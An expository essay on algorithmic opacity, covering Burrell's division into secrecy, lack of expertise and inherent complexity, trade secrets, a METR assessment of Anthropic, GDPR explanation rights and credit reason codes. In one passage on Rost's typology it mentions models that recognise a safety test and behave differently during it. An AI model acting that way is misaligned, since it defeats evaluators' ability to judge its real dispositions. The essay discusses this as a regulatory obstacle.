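# Three sources of algorithmic opacity: deliberate withholding, lack of expertise and the inherent complexity of learned models

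## What it means for an algorithm to be opaque, and to whom

An algorithm is opaque to a person who cannot know how or why it produced its output. This matters when banks, courts, employers or governments use software to score, rank or sort people. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: the owner of a system may hide how it works, the people it affects may lack the skill to read it, or the system may work in a way that nobody can follow.

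When a bank refuses a loan because a computer program rated the risk too high, the applicant may be unable to find out why for any of three reasons. The bank may know but decline to say, because it treats its scoring method as a trade secret. It may hand over the whole program to an applicant who cannot read code. Or the bank's own engineers may be unable to explain the decision, even with full access to the program. The applicant is equally ignorant in each case, but a law requiring banks to publish their software would remove only the ignorance caused by secrecy.

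### Opacity as a relation between a person and a system

Philosophers usually start from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity therefore depends on both the person and the time. An engineer who cannot explain a model's decision today may be able to after a month of analysis, so a model can stop being opaque to her without changing. What counts as relevant also varies with the person. Humphreys observed that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

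Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given X's nature, could never know all of the process's relevant elements. He thought most computer simulations meet this condition for humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that this impossibility is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power. Better tools of analysis can therefore reduce the opacity.

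Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, define an "epistemically relevant element" as a step in a justification. A process is then opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all. The definition joins these conditions with "and", but their explanation treats either one as enough. A person may lack access because a computer generates and discards steps faster than anyone can read them. Or a person may have a complete record and still be unable to survey it, since a justification is surveyable only if it is finite in length and the person can check it in finite time. Prior knowledge makes the checking faster. Most people could not justify every step in the execution of a machine-code program that prints "hello world", but someone who understands the processor's circuits can write such a program and do so, and for that person it is not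 opaque.

The emphasis on justification suits the loan case. Müller (2025) writes in *Deep opacity in AI* that a person who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants reasons, and that a purely causal account would not satisfy the request. A printout of every multiplication behind the score would be a complete causal record, but it would not answer the applicant's question. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys's idea as an inability to follow the steps in time to be of use to the person who must decide. On this reading, opacity depends partly on how much time, effort or money it is worth spending to examine the algorithm.

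Zednik uses a loan-scoring system much like the one above to show that different people lack different knowledge about it. The teller who types in the application must know the format of each field, such as whether the year of birth comes first or last. The back-office employee who makes the decision must know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about their life counted against them. An examiner from a regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. The engineer needs to know the internal variables that connect the input to the output so that she can efficiently fix what the examiner finds. Several of these people need to know what the system's numbers represent in the world, which they can learn without looking inside it.

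The statement "the model is a black box" is incomplete unless it specifies who cannot understand the model and which question about it they cannot answer. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) distinguishes the opacity of a single decision from the opacity of a system's general rules and assumptions. For example, a bank could publish the principles behind its scoring, and an applicant might still not know why the bank refused them.

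### Learning algorithms, models and weights

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and for most of the history of computing a person wrote the steps. A bank's programmer might have written a rule to refuse a loan if the applicant's monthly debts exceeded half of their monthly income. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a learning algorithm, which works through the records of past borrowers and adjusts the numbers in a formula, called weights, until the formula's outputs match as closely as possible who repaid and who did not. The formula with its weights filled in is the trained model, which scores new applicants.

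In the simplest case the model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × age + w₃ × debts + …

Anyone who knows what the inputs mean can read such a formula, since a large negative w₃ means that debts count heavily against the applicant. A neural network chains many such sums. Each unit computes one, passes it through a simple curve or threshold, and sends the result to other units. The units sit in layers, with an input layer, an output layer and "hidden" layers between them. Deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning since about 2012, uses networks with more than one hidden layer. Current language models are among the largest, with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026).

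Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but they do not normally choose the values of the weights. In that sense, Zednik writes, they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Reading the code alone therefore does little to explain a decision. The program that runs a neural network consists largely of instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same program could score loans or sort photographs, depending on the weights.

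*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns how a finished network gets from input to output, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. Designers may not understand how the network learned even with full access to the training process. An applicant's question is nearly always about prediction, while an engineer who wants to know where a bias came from is asking about learning.

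### Burrell's three causes and the removal test

Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) deals with systems that classify and rank people or things, such as credit scoring, search engines and spam filters. She named three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate withholding by companies or states. The second is lack of expertise, which she called technical illiteracy, the gap between people who can read and write code and people who cannot. The third is inherent complexity, which arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful. She described it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many variables and the way people reason, and illustrated it with a digit recogniser and a spam filter.

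Burrell objected to treating opacity as one problem. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had documented how financial and internet firms hide their methods, and a natural response was to demand that they open their code to the public, or at least to an auditor, which makes sense if secrecy is the cause. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing Burrell's article on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), relabelled her three forms intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and agreed that the debate had often conflated them. Burrell argued that each form needs its own remedy. Disclosure and audits address secrecy, while wider technical education addresses illiteracy, as do journalists and other intermediaries who can read code on the public's behalf. None of these remedies does much about a model that experts cannot follow. The options for such a model are to replace it with a simpler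 one, find better ways of analysing it, or keep it away from decisions where people are owed reasons.

Her claim about remedies can easily be turned into a removal test. For a given person and question, such as an applicant asking why a bank refused them, the test is which change would let that person understand. If the applicant would understand once the bank disclosed everything it holds, including the program, the weights, the data and its internal reports, the obstacle was deliberate withholding. If the applicant would also need a specialist's training, lack of expertise was an obstacle. If a trained applicant with full access still would not understand, the remaining obstacle is inherent complexity, and only a different model or a new method of analysis could help.

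An algorithm can be opaque for more than one reason. A bank may keep secret a model that its own engineers cannot explain, so disclosure would be necessary but not sufficient for outsiders to understand it. The test also needs a time limit, because an expert with unlimited time could trace a good deal that no expert will ever trace in practice. Humphreys included a time, t, in his definition for the same reason.

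Other writers have drawn similar divisions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of simulations and machine learning in astronomy, sets aside restrictions on access and opacity that arises only for some users, to concentrate on computational complexity that affects all users equally. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses only two categories. "Accidental" opacity comes from avoidable conditions such as institutional secrecy, inadequate documentation and poor interface design, while "per se" opacity is intrinsic to complex models and remains even for expert users. A regulator could use this coarser split to judge whether a problem is fixable, but not to decide whether to order disclosure or fund teaching.

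Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Burrell's reasoning to AI regulation and distinguished six forms of opacity rather than three. Rost judged that disclosure would be sufficient for trade secrets. It would be partially sufficient when the volume of systems overwhelms reviewers, or when legal norms lose their meaning as standards bodies translate them into technical specifications. It would be insufficient when inspectors cannot count or measure capabilities, when models recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, or when companies write, run and interpret their own tests. Rost drew the typology from six regulatory arrangements and offers it as a hypothesis.

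Most of the additions look compatible with Burrell's three causes. The American medical regulator, the FDA, has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Its staff could review any one of them, and more trained reviewers would remove the obstacle of numbers, so this resembles an institutional lack of expertise. A model that behaves differently under test is a harder case, but an evaluator who could read its weights and see what it was disposed to do would not have to rely on the test. Inherent complexity prevents that, and the model's changed behaviour adds to the difficulty. Self-policing companies present a different kind of problem, because outsiders may lack power more than knowledge. A fully informed public could still have no means of objecting.

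### A division by who is in the dark

Müller sorts cases by asking who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity the users or the people affected do not know what the system does, although the institution that runs it could find out. Under standard opacity, the ordinary "black box", the experts do not know either. Deep opacity is the condition in which experts could not possibly know, however hard they tried. His example of it concerns data. Suppose the bank strips the names from its loan records and releases them for research. Nobody can guarantee that the records will stay anonymous, because nobody knows what future methods of analysis will extract from them or what they will reveal in combination with some other dataset. (The word "deep" has nothing to do with deep learning here.)

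| Cause in Burrell's division | Who lacks the knowledge | Level in Müller's division | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate withholding | Everyone the owner shuts out | Shallow | Disclosure |
| Lack of expertise | People without the training | Shallow, with a poor fit | Training, or an expert's help |
| Inherent complexity | Everyone, including the developers | Standard | A different model or method of analysis |
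| No counterpart | Everyone, permanently | Deep | Nothing, while the data still carry information |

The poor fit in the second row reflects a real disagreement. Müller describes shallow opacity as the result of a decision by a party in power that could supply a justification if it wanted to, which amounts to secrecy. Suppose an applicant has the full program but cannot read it. Experts understand the program and the applicant does not, so the case counts as shallow opacity if we classify by who understands, yet the bank has hidden nothing. One could argue that the bank might have written a plain-language summary and chose not to, but a fair summary is sometimes hard to write, and in those cases the applicant's lack of training causes the opacity.

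Outside experts also complicate classifying opacity by who lacks the knowledge. If a bank refuses to let a university statistician examine its model, the model is opaque to an expert even if it is simple. The classification therefore has to specify that "experts" means experts with access. The removal test, which asks what would remove the opacity, needs no such qualification, because disclosure alone would be enough for the statistician.

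Müller also objects to Burrell's introductory sentence, which describes opacity from the standpoint of someone who receives a decision and has little concrete sense of how or why it was made. He calls this a special case, shallow opacity. The objection is fair to the sentence but less fair to the article, because Burrell's third form of opacity also applies to experts. Deep opacity does go beyond anything in Burrell, but it concerns what a body of data might one day reveal, while an applicant who asks why a model refused a loan is asking about a decision already made.

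### Opacity, unpredictability and error

People often use "opaque" for systems that are merely hard to predict. Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams, whom Müller quotes, applied the term "technological opacity" in 2016 to behaviour that may be "hard to understand or predict". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats unpredictability as something that opacity can cause, which is more accurate because each can occur alone. If a bank granted loans by drawing names at random, every applicant would understand the procedure completely, but none could foresee the result. Conversely, a clerk who has watched a scoring model for years may forecast nearly every refusal without knowing what in the model produces it. Language models generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, so they can answer the same question differently on different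 occasions. That randomness would remain even if someone understood the model perfectly.

Opacity is also different from error. A bank could publish a lending rule with a misplaced decimal point, and the rule would be transparent but wrong. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a process they cannot survey, provided the process is reliable. They list four grounds for judging it reliable: verification and validation of the program, checks that its results are robust, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They write about scientific simulation, but they expect much of the argument to apply to other uses of computers where similar checks exist. A bank, for example, can confirm that its model is accurate by comparing scores with later repayments, without learning how the model works.

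An applicant or a regulator may still have questions that a model's accuracy does not settle. Zednik retells a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the pictures correctly, but it was responding to the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A loan model could likewise have an excellent record while relying on where applicants were born, and the repayment figures alone would not reveal it.

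## Opacity by deliberate withholding

Opacity is due to deliberate withholding when a person or organisation has information and could release it but chooses not to. For example, a bank may keep its scoring formula from applicants. If the bank has never measured how often it wrongly refuses people, though, it is not withholding that figure. The definition applies whatever the motive, so it covers both a bank that conceals discrimination and a tax office that keeps its audit rules from tax cheats.

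It can be hard to say who is withholding. A city may buy a scoring program under a contract that forbids it to show anyone the code. The vendor is then withholding the code from the city's residents, but the city agreed to the terms. An owner can also disclose some information about a program, such as its code, weights, training data, test results or the goal its designers set, and withhold the rest.

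### Four reasons for secrecy

The most common reason for withholding an algorithm is competition. A company that spends years developing a scoring method may never recover the cost if rivals can copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept this argument for accurate commercial systems, which often take a large investment to build. But trade secret protection is normally limited, because rivals may take a product apart to see how it works or invent the same thing independently. The law assumes that this takes longer when the original invention cost more.

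The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that reverse engineering, which normally limits trade secrecy, often fails for decision systems. A rival can buy an engine and dismantle it, but a bank's scoring model produces only individual decisions, scattered among thousands of applicants. The bank also has cheaply collected records of its own past borrowers that nobody else can get. Its secret may therefore last indefinitely even if the model cost little to build. Public bodies have an even weaker claim to trade secrecy, because the public has already paid for the innovation when a government designs its own system, and the contract price can cover the developer's costs when it commissions one. New York City officials still cite trade secrets among their reasons for not telling parents how the city's school admissions lottery works.

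Owners also fear that people will game the system by making themselves look more eligible than they are. If a tax office published its exact audit triggers, evaders would know how to stay just below them. But people can respond to disclosure in better ways. A loan applicant who learns that debts count heavily and pays some off becomes a safer borrower. A qualified woman who learns that a hiring program marks down CVs for signs of gender can correct the program's mistake by removing those signs from hers.

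Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The system must measure something only loosely related to the real criterion, people must be able to change the feature it measures (they can't change their age, for example), the change must be easy enough to be worth making, and it must leave them no more deserving than before. A charity that looks for committed staff could safely reveal that it wants five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because few people without the commitment would do that much. If it accepted a single ten-hour stint, applicants could easily game the rule, but the rule would also be a poor guide to commitment. An owner who says that disclosure would ruin the system may therefore be admitting that the system is not very good. But some accurate methods do depend on secrecy. Police can accurately identify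 gang members by watching a hideout, for example, but only until the gang finds out and moves.

A third reason, which owners seldom state openly, is to avoid regulators. Pasquale described this in *The Black Box Society* (2015), where he used "opacity" as a blanket term for "remediable incomprehensibility". "Remediable" limits the term to ignorance that people could cure, which excludes a model that nobody can follow. He distinguished physical or technical barriers to access, legal duties of silence, and obfuscation, in which a firm overwhelms an investigator with material. In his example of obfuscation, a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages, which can conceal what matters even if the firm has handed over everything.

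The best argument for withholding some information from regulators is that staff may stop writing down their doubts if any internal memo could become evidence against the company. But withholding it can also hide wrongdoing. Amazon developed a program to screen CVs, found that it systematically disadvantaged women, and scrapped it. An applicant rejected by such a program could not discover the pattern from a single refusal.

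The last reason for withholding is that the knowledge is dangerous. If a developer finds a prompt that makes its model give working instructions for a biological weapon, publishing the prompt would help anyone who wanted to make one. This can justify secrecy even when no competitor or profit is involved. It is also the easiest reason to abuse, because outsiders cannot test the claim without seeing the material, and knowledge that would be dangerous in a rival's hands is often commercially valuable too.

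### Decision-makers as agents of the public

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot fully observe what the agent does. Car owners have this problem with mechanics. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the people who design, buy and run decision systems are agents of the public, and that some of them use secrecy for their own benefit.

The claim is uncontroversial for a government agency, which exercises power delegated by the public. Cofone and Strandburg extend it to private employers, landlords, schools and lenders, because laws on discrimination and consumer protection make them responsible for decisions that are not arbitrary or biased. They leave open how far such duties should go. A bank could reply that it acts for its shareholders, and that the law only limits what it may do for them. But a regulator cannot enforce those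 limits without seeing when a bank breaks them, so the case for some disclosure does not depend on calling the bank an agent.

Agents whom nobody can observe may put in too little effort, or focus on preventing the mistakes that others will notice. The public hears about it when a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but rarely hears about defendants who were jailed unnecessarily. Cofone and Strandburg cite an investigation which found that more than 99% of the predictions from PredPol, a program that predicts crime for police departments, were wrong. They explain that police complain when the program misses a crime, while the people it wrongly flags have no say. Replacing human decision-makers with software does not solve the problem, because the same incentives then apply to whoever designs or buys the software.

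Disclosure exposes the owner to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of its benefits go to other people. Owners therefore tend to overstate the dangers of disclosure even when they have nothing scandalous to hide. Some may choose a model that nobody can follow when a simpler one would do nearly as well, and then say they cannot explain its decisions. Under the removal test, this would count as inherent complexity, although the owner chose the model.

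### Error patterns as a trigger for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that owners of important decision systems should always publish figures showing how outcomes differ between social groups, along with an error profile, which gives the rate of each kind of mistake for each group. Neither would help a rival copy the system or an applicant cheat it. A regulator would use the figures to decide what else to ask for.

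If a system makes few errors of any kind for any group, its owner has probably served the public well and has the strongest claim to trade secrecy. If it makes many false positives and many false negatives, the regulator should nearly always order disclosure, because there is little worthwhile innovation to protect. Most of the difficult cases lie between these extremes, where the balance between the two kinds of error matters. Some imbalance is desirable. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family does more harm than giving it to a family that could manage without. If a system's errors fall mostly on one side, its owner should therefore have to justify the imbalance. If the errors also fall differently on different groups, there should be a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so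 that the owner must disclose more unless it can give a good explanation.

Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in each group would repay a loan. The numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Would default | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongful refusals | 9 | 5 |
| Wrongful approvals | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | 10 | 10 |
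| Loans approved | 52 | 60 |

The bank can truthfully say that its model is 90% accurate for both groups, even though the bank refuses 15% of the creditworthy people in Group A (9 out of 60) and only about 8% of those in Group B (5 out of 60). Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern disparate asymmetry, and they find it in COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending.

Under their proposal, the bank would first have to explain the gap. It might say that it has few records of past borrowers from Group A and is cautious when data are scarce. A regulator could then ask how much it would cost to collect more data. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the regulator could order further disclosure in stages. The first stage might cover where the training data came from and how well they represent each group, and later stages might cover a general description of the model or parts of its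 code. An auditor could see details that the bank kept from applicants and competitors.

The table's figures are hard to obtain in practice because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Somebody has to estimate the number of wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or using the data on which the developer tested the model. They regard an owner's failure to produce any estimate as a warning sign in itself. Groups of 100 are also too small, since a difference between nine refusals and five could easily be chance. And if one group repays less often than the other, their error patterns can differ without any misconduct. These are good reasons to let the bank rebut the presumption instead of penalising it for the figures alone.

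### What AI developers withhold

The test works best for yes-or-no decisions. For companies that build large general-purpose models, the fullest measure of secrecy is an annual index of what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each specifying something a company could disclose about the resources that go into a model, the model itself, or its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For the six companies scored without such a report, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search.

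| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025 the scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the economic effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models but averaged only 30.

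The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The first two editions used the same indicators, but Wan and colleagues revised them substantially for 2025, for example by adding questions about how companies acquire data. The set of companies also changed, and the new entrants included xAI, one of the two lowest scorers. Some of the decline is real, though. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

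A missing disclosure does not always mean deliberate withholding, since a company may never have studied its model's effect on the economy. The 2024 edition gives better evidence of withholding. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and they could evidently have disclosed much of it earlier. IBM's score also suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do tended to disclose more.

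### Anthropic's redactions in METR's report

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allowed METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

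METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Its list of sources, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, employee surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

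METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

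Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that the report did not make its evidence transparent, and that the public had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

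McCandlish's two reasons, competition and dangerous knowledge, support the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. The roadmap argument is plausible, since a method that speeds up one laboratory would probably speed up others. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a clear interest in protecting its lead. Still, it let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, which no one without access to the unpublished material could have done, and stated that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL.

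Outsiders can check part of METR's case by testing Anthropic's released models and comparing the scores over time. But thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace has not changed. The evidence for acceleration is much stronger with the unreleased models included. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outsiders cannot run these models, see which changes in Anthropic's methods produced the gains, or check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck. They also cannot judge whether another analyst would have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, which is a serious gap because, as Infobae notes, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

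Outside evaluators can be given access without redaction on this scale. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report said so. In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. That would tell readers more than the redaction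 alone, although they would still have to trust METR's judgment.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Anthropic decided for itself what METR could publish. European data protection law leaves disclosure to a court or regulator when a company has used an automated system to make an important decision about someone. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, relying on the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

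The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A firm might satisfy the requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if their debts had been €2,000 lower.

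The Court also ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. A country may not decide in advance, through a general rule, that trade secrets prevail, as Austrian law had tended to do. Firms can therefore still withhold information, but only if the authority or court agrees. Applicants have to trust the authority's judgement, much as readers of the redacted report have to trust METR's, but the authority, unlike METR, can order disclosure.

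The right is also narrow in scope. It covers an individual asking about a decision a machine made about them, not a citizen who wants to know how fast an AI company is advancing. Laws on general-purpose and frontier models (the most capable ones) address some of that wider secrecy. The EU's AI Act, as enacted, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation, which they must give to regulators on request but need not publish.

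California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see these summaries. The act does not expressly require companies to publish how quickly their research is accelerating. It lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted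 version for five years.

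## Opacity from lack of expertise

A system is opaque to a person through lack of expertise when its owner has disclosed everything and others can understand the disclosure, but that person cannot. The missing skill may be something other than programming. A programmer may not know what a regression coefficient is, and a statistician may not know that lenders write "DTI" for the ratio of debts to income.

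### Code as a text for two readers

Burrell explained this form of opacity by pointing out that code has two readers. One is the computer, which needs exact grammar and complete instructions. The other is a programmer who may have to repair or extend the program later and needs to see what each part is for. Programmers therefore choose sensible names and add comments, which are notes to human readers that the computer ignores. These two lines do the same thing when a computer runs them:

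`if d / m > 0.5: refuse()`

`if monthly_debts / monthly_income > 0.5: refuse()`

Most people could guess what the second line does. But a real scoring program may have thousands of lines, and its programmers wrote the names and comments for colleagues who already knew the field, not for applicants.

Burrell proposed teaching "computational thinking" more widely, which takes years. Her other remedy, relying on intermediaries such as journalists who can read code, is quicker, though many journalists would need training first. Code literacy helps less with machine learning than with rules a programmer wrote, because interpreting a model's weights also requires knowledge of statistics.

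### Applicants, officials and engineers

The remedy depends on who lacks the expertise. A short, accurate summary may be enough for applicants if it lets them check the facts that counted against them and see what they could change.

Judges and regulators need more, because they have to check whether the bank's summary is true. A court that receives a firm's trade secrets under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling gains little if nobody there can understand them. Officials can call expert witnesses, but they must know enough to ask the right questions and notice an evasive answer.

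Legal training alone may not prepare people to understand explanations of automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts assessed explanations of credit decisions under the GDPR. One method showed how different facts about the applicant would have changed the result. The experts disagreed about whether these explanations were easy to follow, and one understood the individual features well but had difficulty with "the explanation model itself". The same problem affects officials who approve a system's decisions one at a time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* warns that putting a human in charge does not ensure that they understand the system well enough to intervene.

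Engineers can lack expertise about their own employer's system. A loan application might pass through a credit bureau's score, a fraud filter from an outside vendor, the bank's own model and a set of rules from its compliance team. Each part may have an engineer who understands it, while nobody can explain why the whole system refused a particular applicant. These engineers need documentation, time to talk with one another and a record of which part produced the refusal, rather than a programming course.

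### Reason codes for refused credit

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give refused applicants a simplified explanation. They do this by sending a notice of the "principal reasons" for the refusal, usually as short standard phrases known as reason codes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two purposes for these notices. They are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders commit to a ground for the decision, and to help applicants improve or correct errors by showing them where they fell short.

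The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the notices. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In the invented example below, the passing mark is 175 points and the applicant scored 125.

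| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Debts | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Payment record | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | none | 50 | 5 |

If the lender names two reasons, they would be length of residence and debts when it compares the applicant with people who just passed, but payment record and debts when it compares the applicant with all applicants. The applicant's idea of what to fix would therefore depend on which comparison the lender chose, and the notice need not mention that choice. The notice also wouldn't show how much improvement is enough. An applicant who matched the average of those who just passed on both length of residence and debts would gain 45 points and still fail by 5.

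*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines how language models explain refused requests, warns that someone who is told only one of three reasons for a refusal may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason or at least disclosing that there are others. The CFPB, however, considers disclosing more than four reasons unlikely to help.

Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But they must name a factor that mattered, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it has no clear connection to creditworthiness. When a lender combines a score with a human assessment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed, so someone at the lender has to know which part that was.

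The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that ticking reasons on the sample form was enough only if those reasons were specific and the principal ones for the decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give accurate reasons did not depend on them.

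In April 2026 the CFPB published a revision of the underlying regulation. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of them to the statement of reasons. But one change makes the reasons less useful for challenging discrimination, because the regulation no longer allows a claim based only on a neutral factor's effect on a protected group. An applicant might learn from a notice that length of residence counted against them and suspect that this factor disadvantages people born abroad, but that effect alone would no longer be grounds for a claim.

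### How people interpret simplified explanations

A true reason may explain very little. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare telling an applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" with telling a child "because I said so". They argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It must also be at least approximately true. This standard allows simplification, which is risky in lending because a simplified account could omit a protected characteristic that affected the decision.

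People may also read more into a simplified explanation than it contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation covered, but when they wanted something it did not cover, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, someone may correctly see that a feature lowered the score and wrongly conclude that increasing that feature would help.

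Giving the participants more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first told users what the current explanation could not show, and why, before offering one that could. In an online study with 316 people, it made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. Simplified explanations may therefore work better if they come with a clear account of their limits.

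### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

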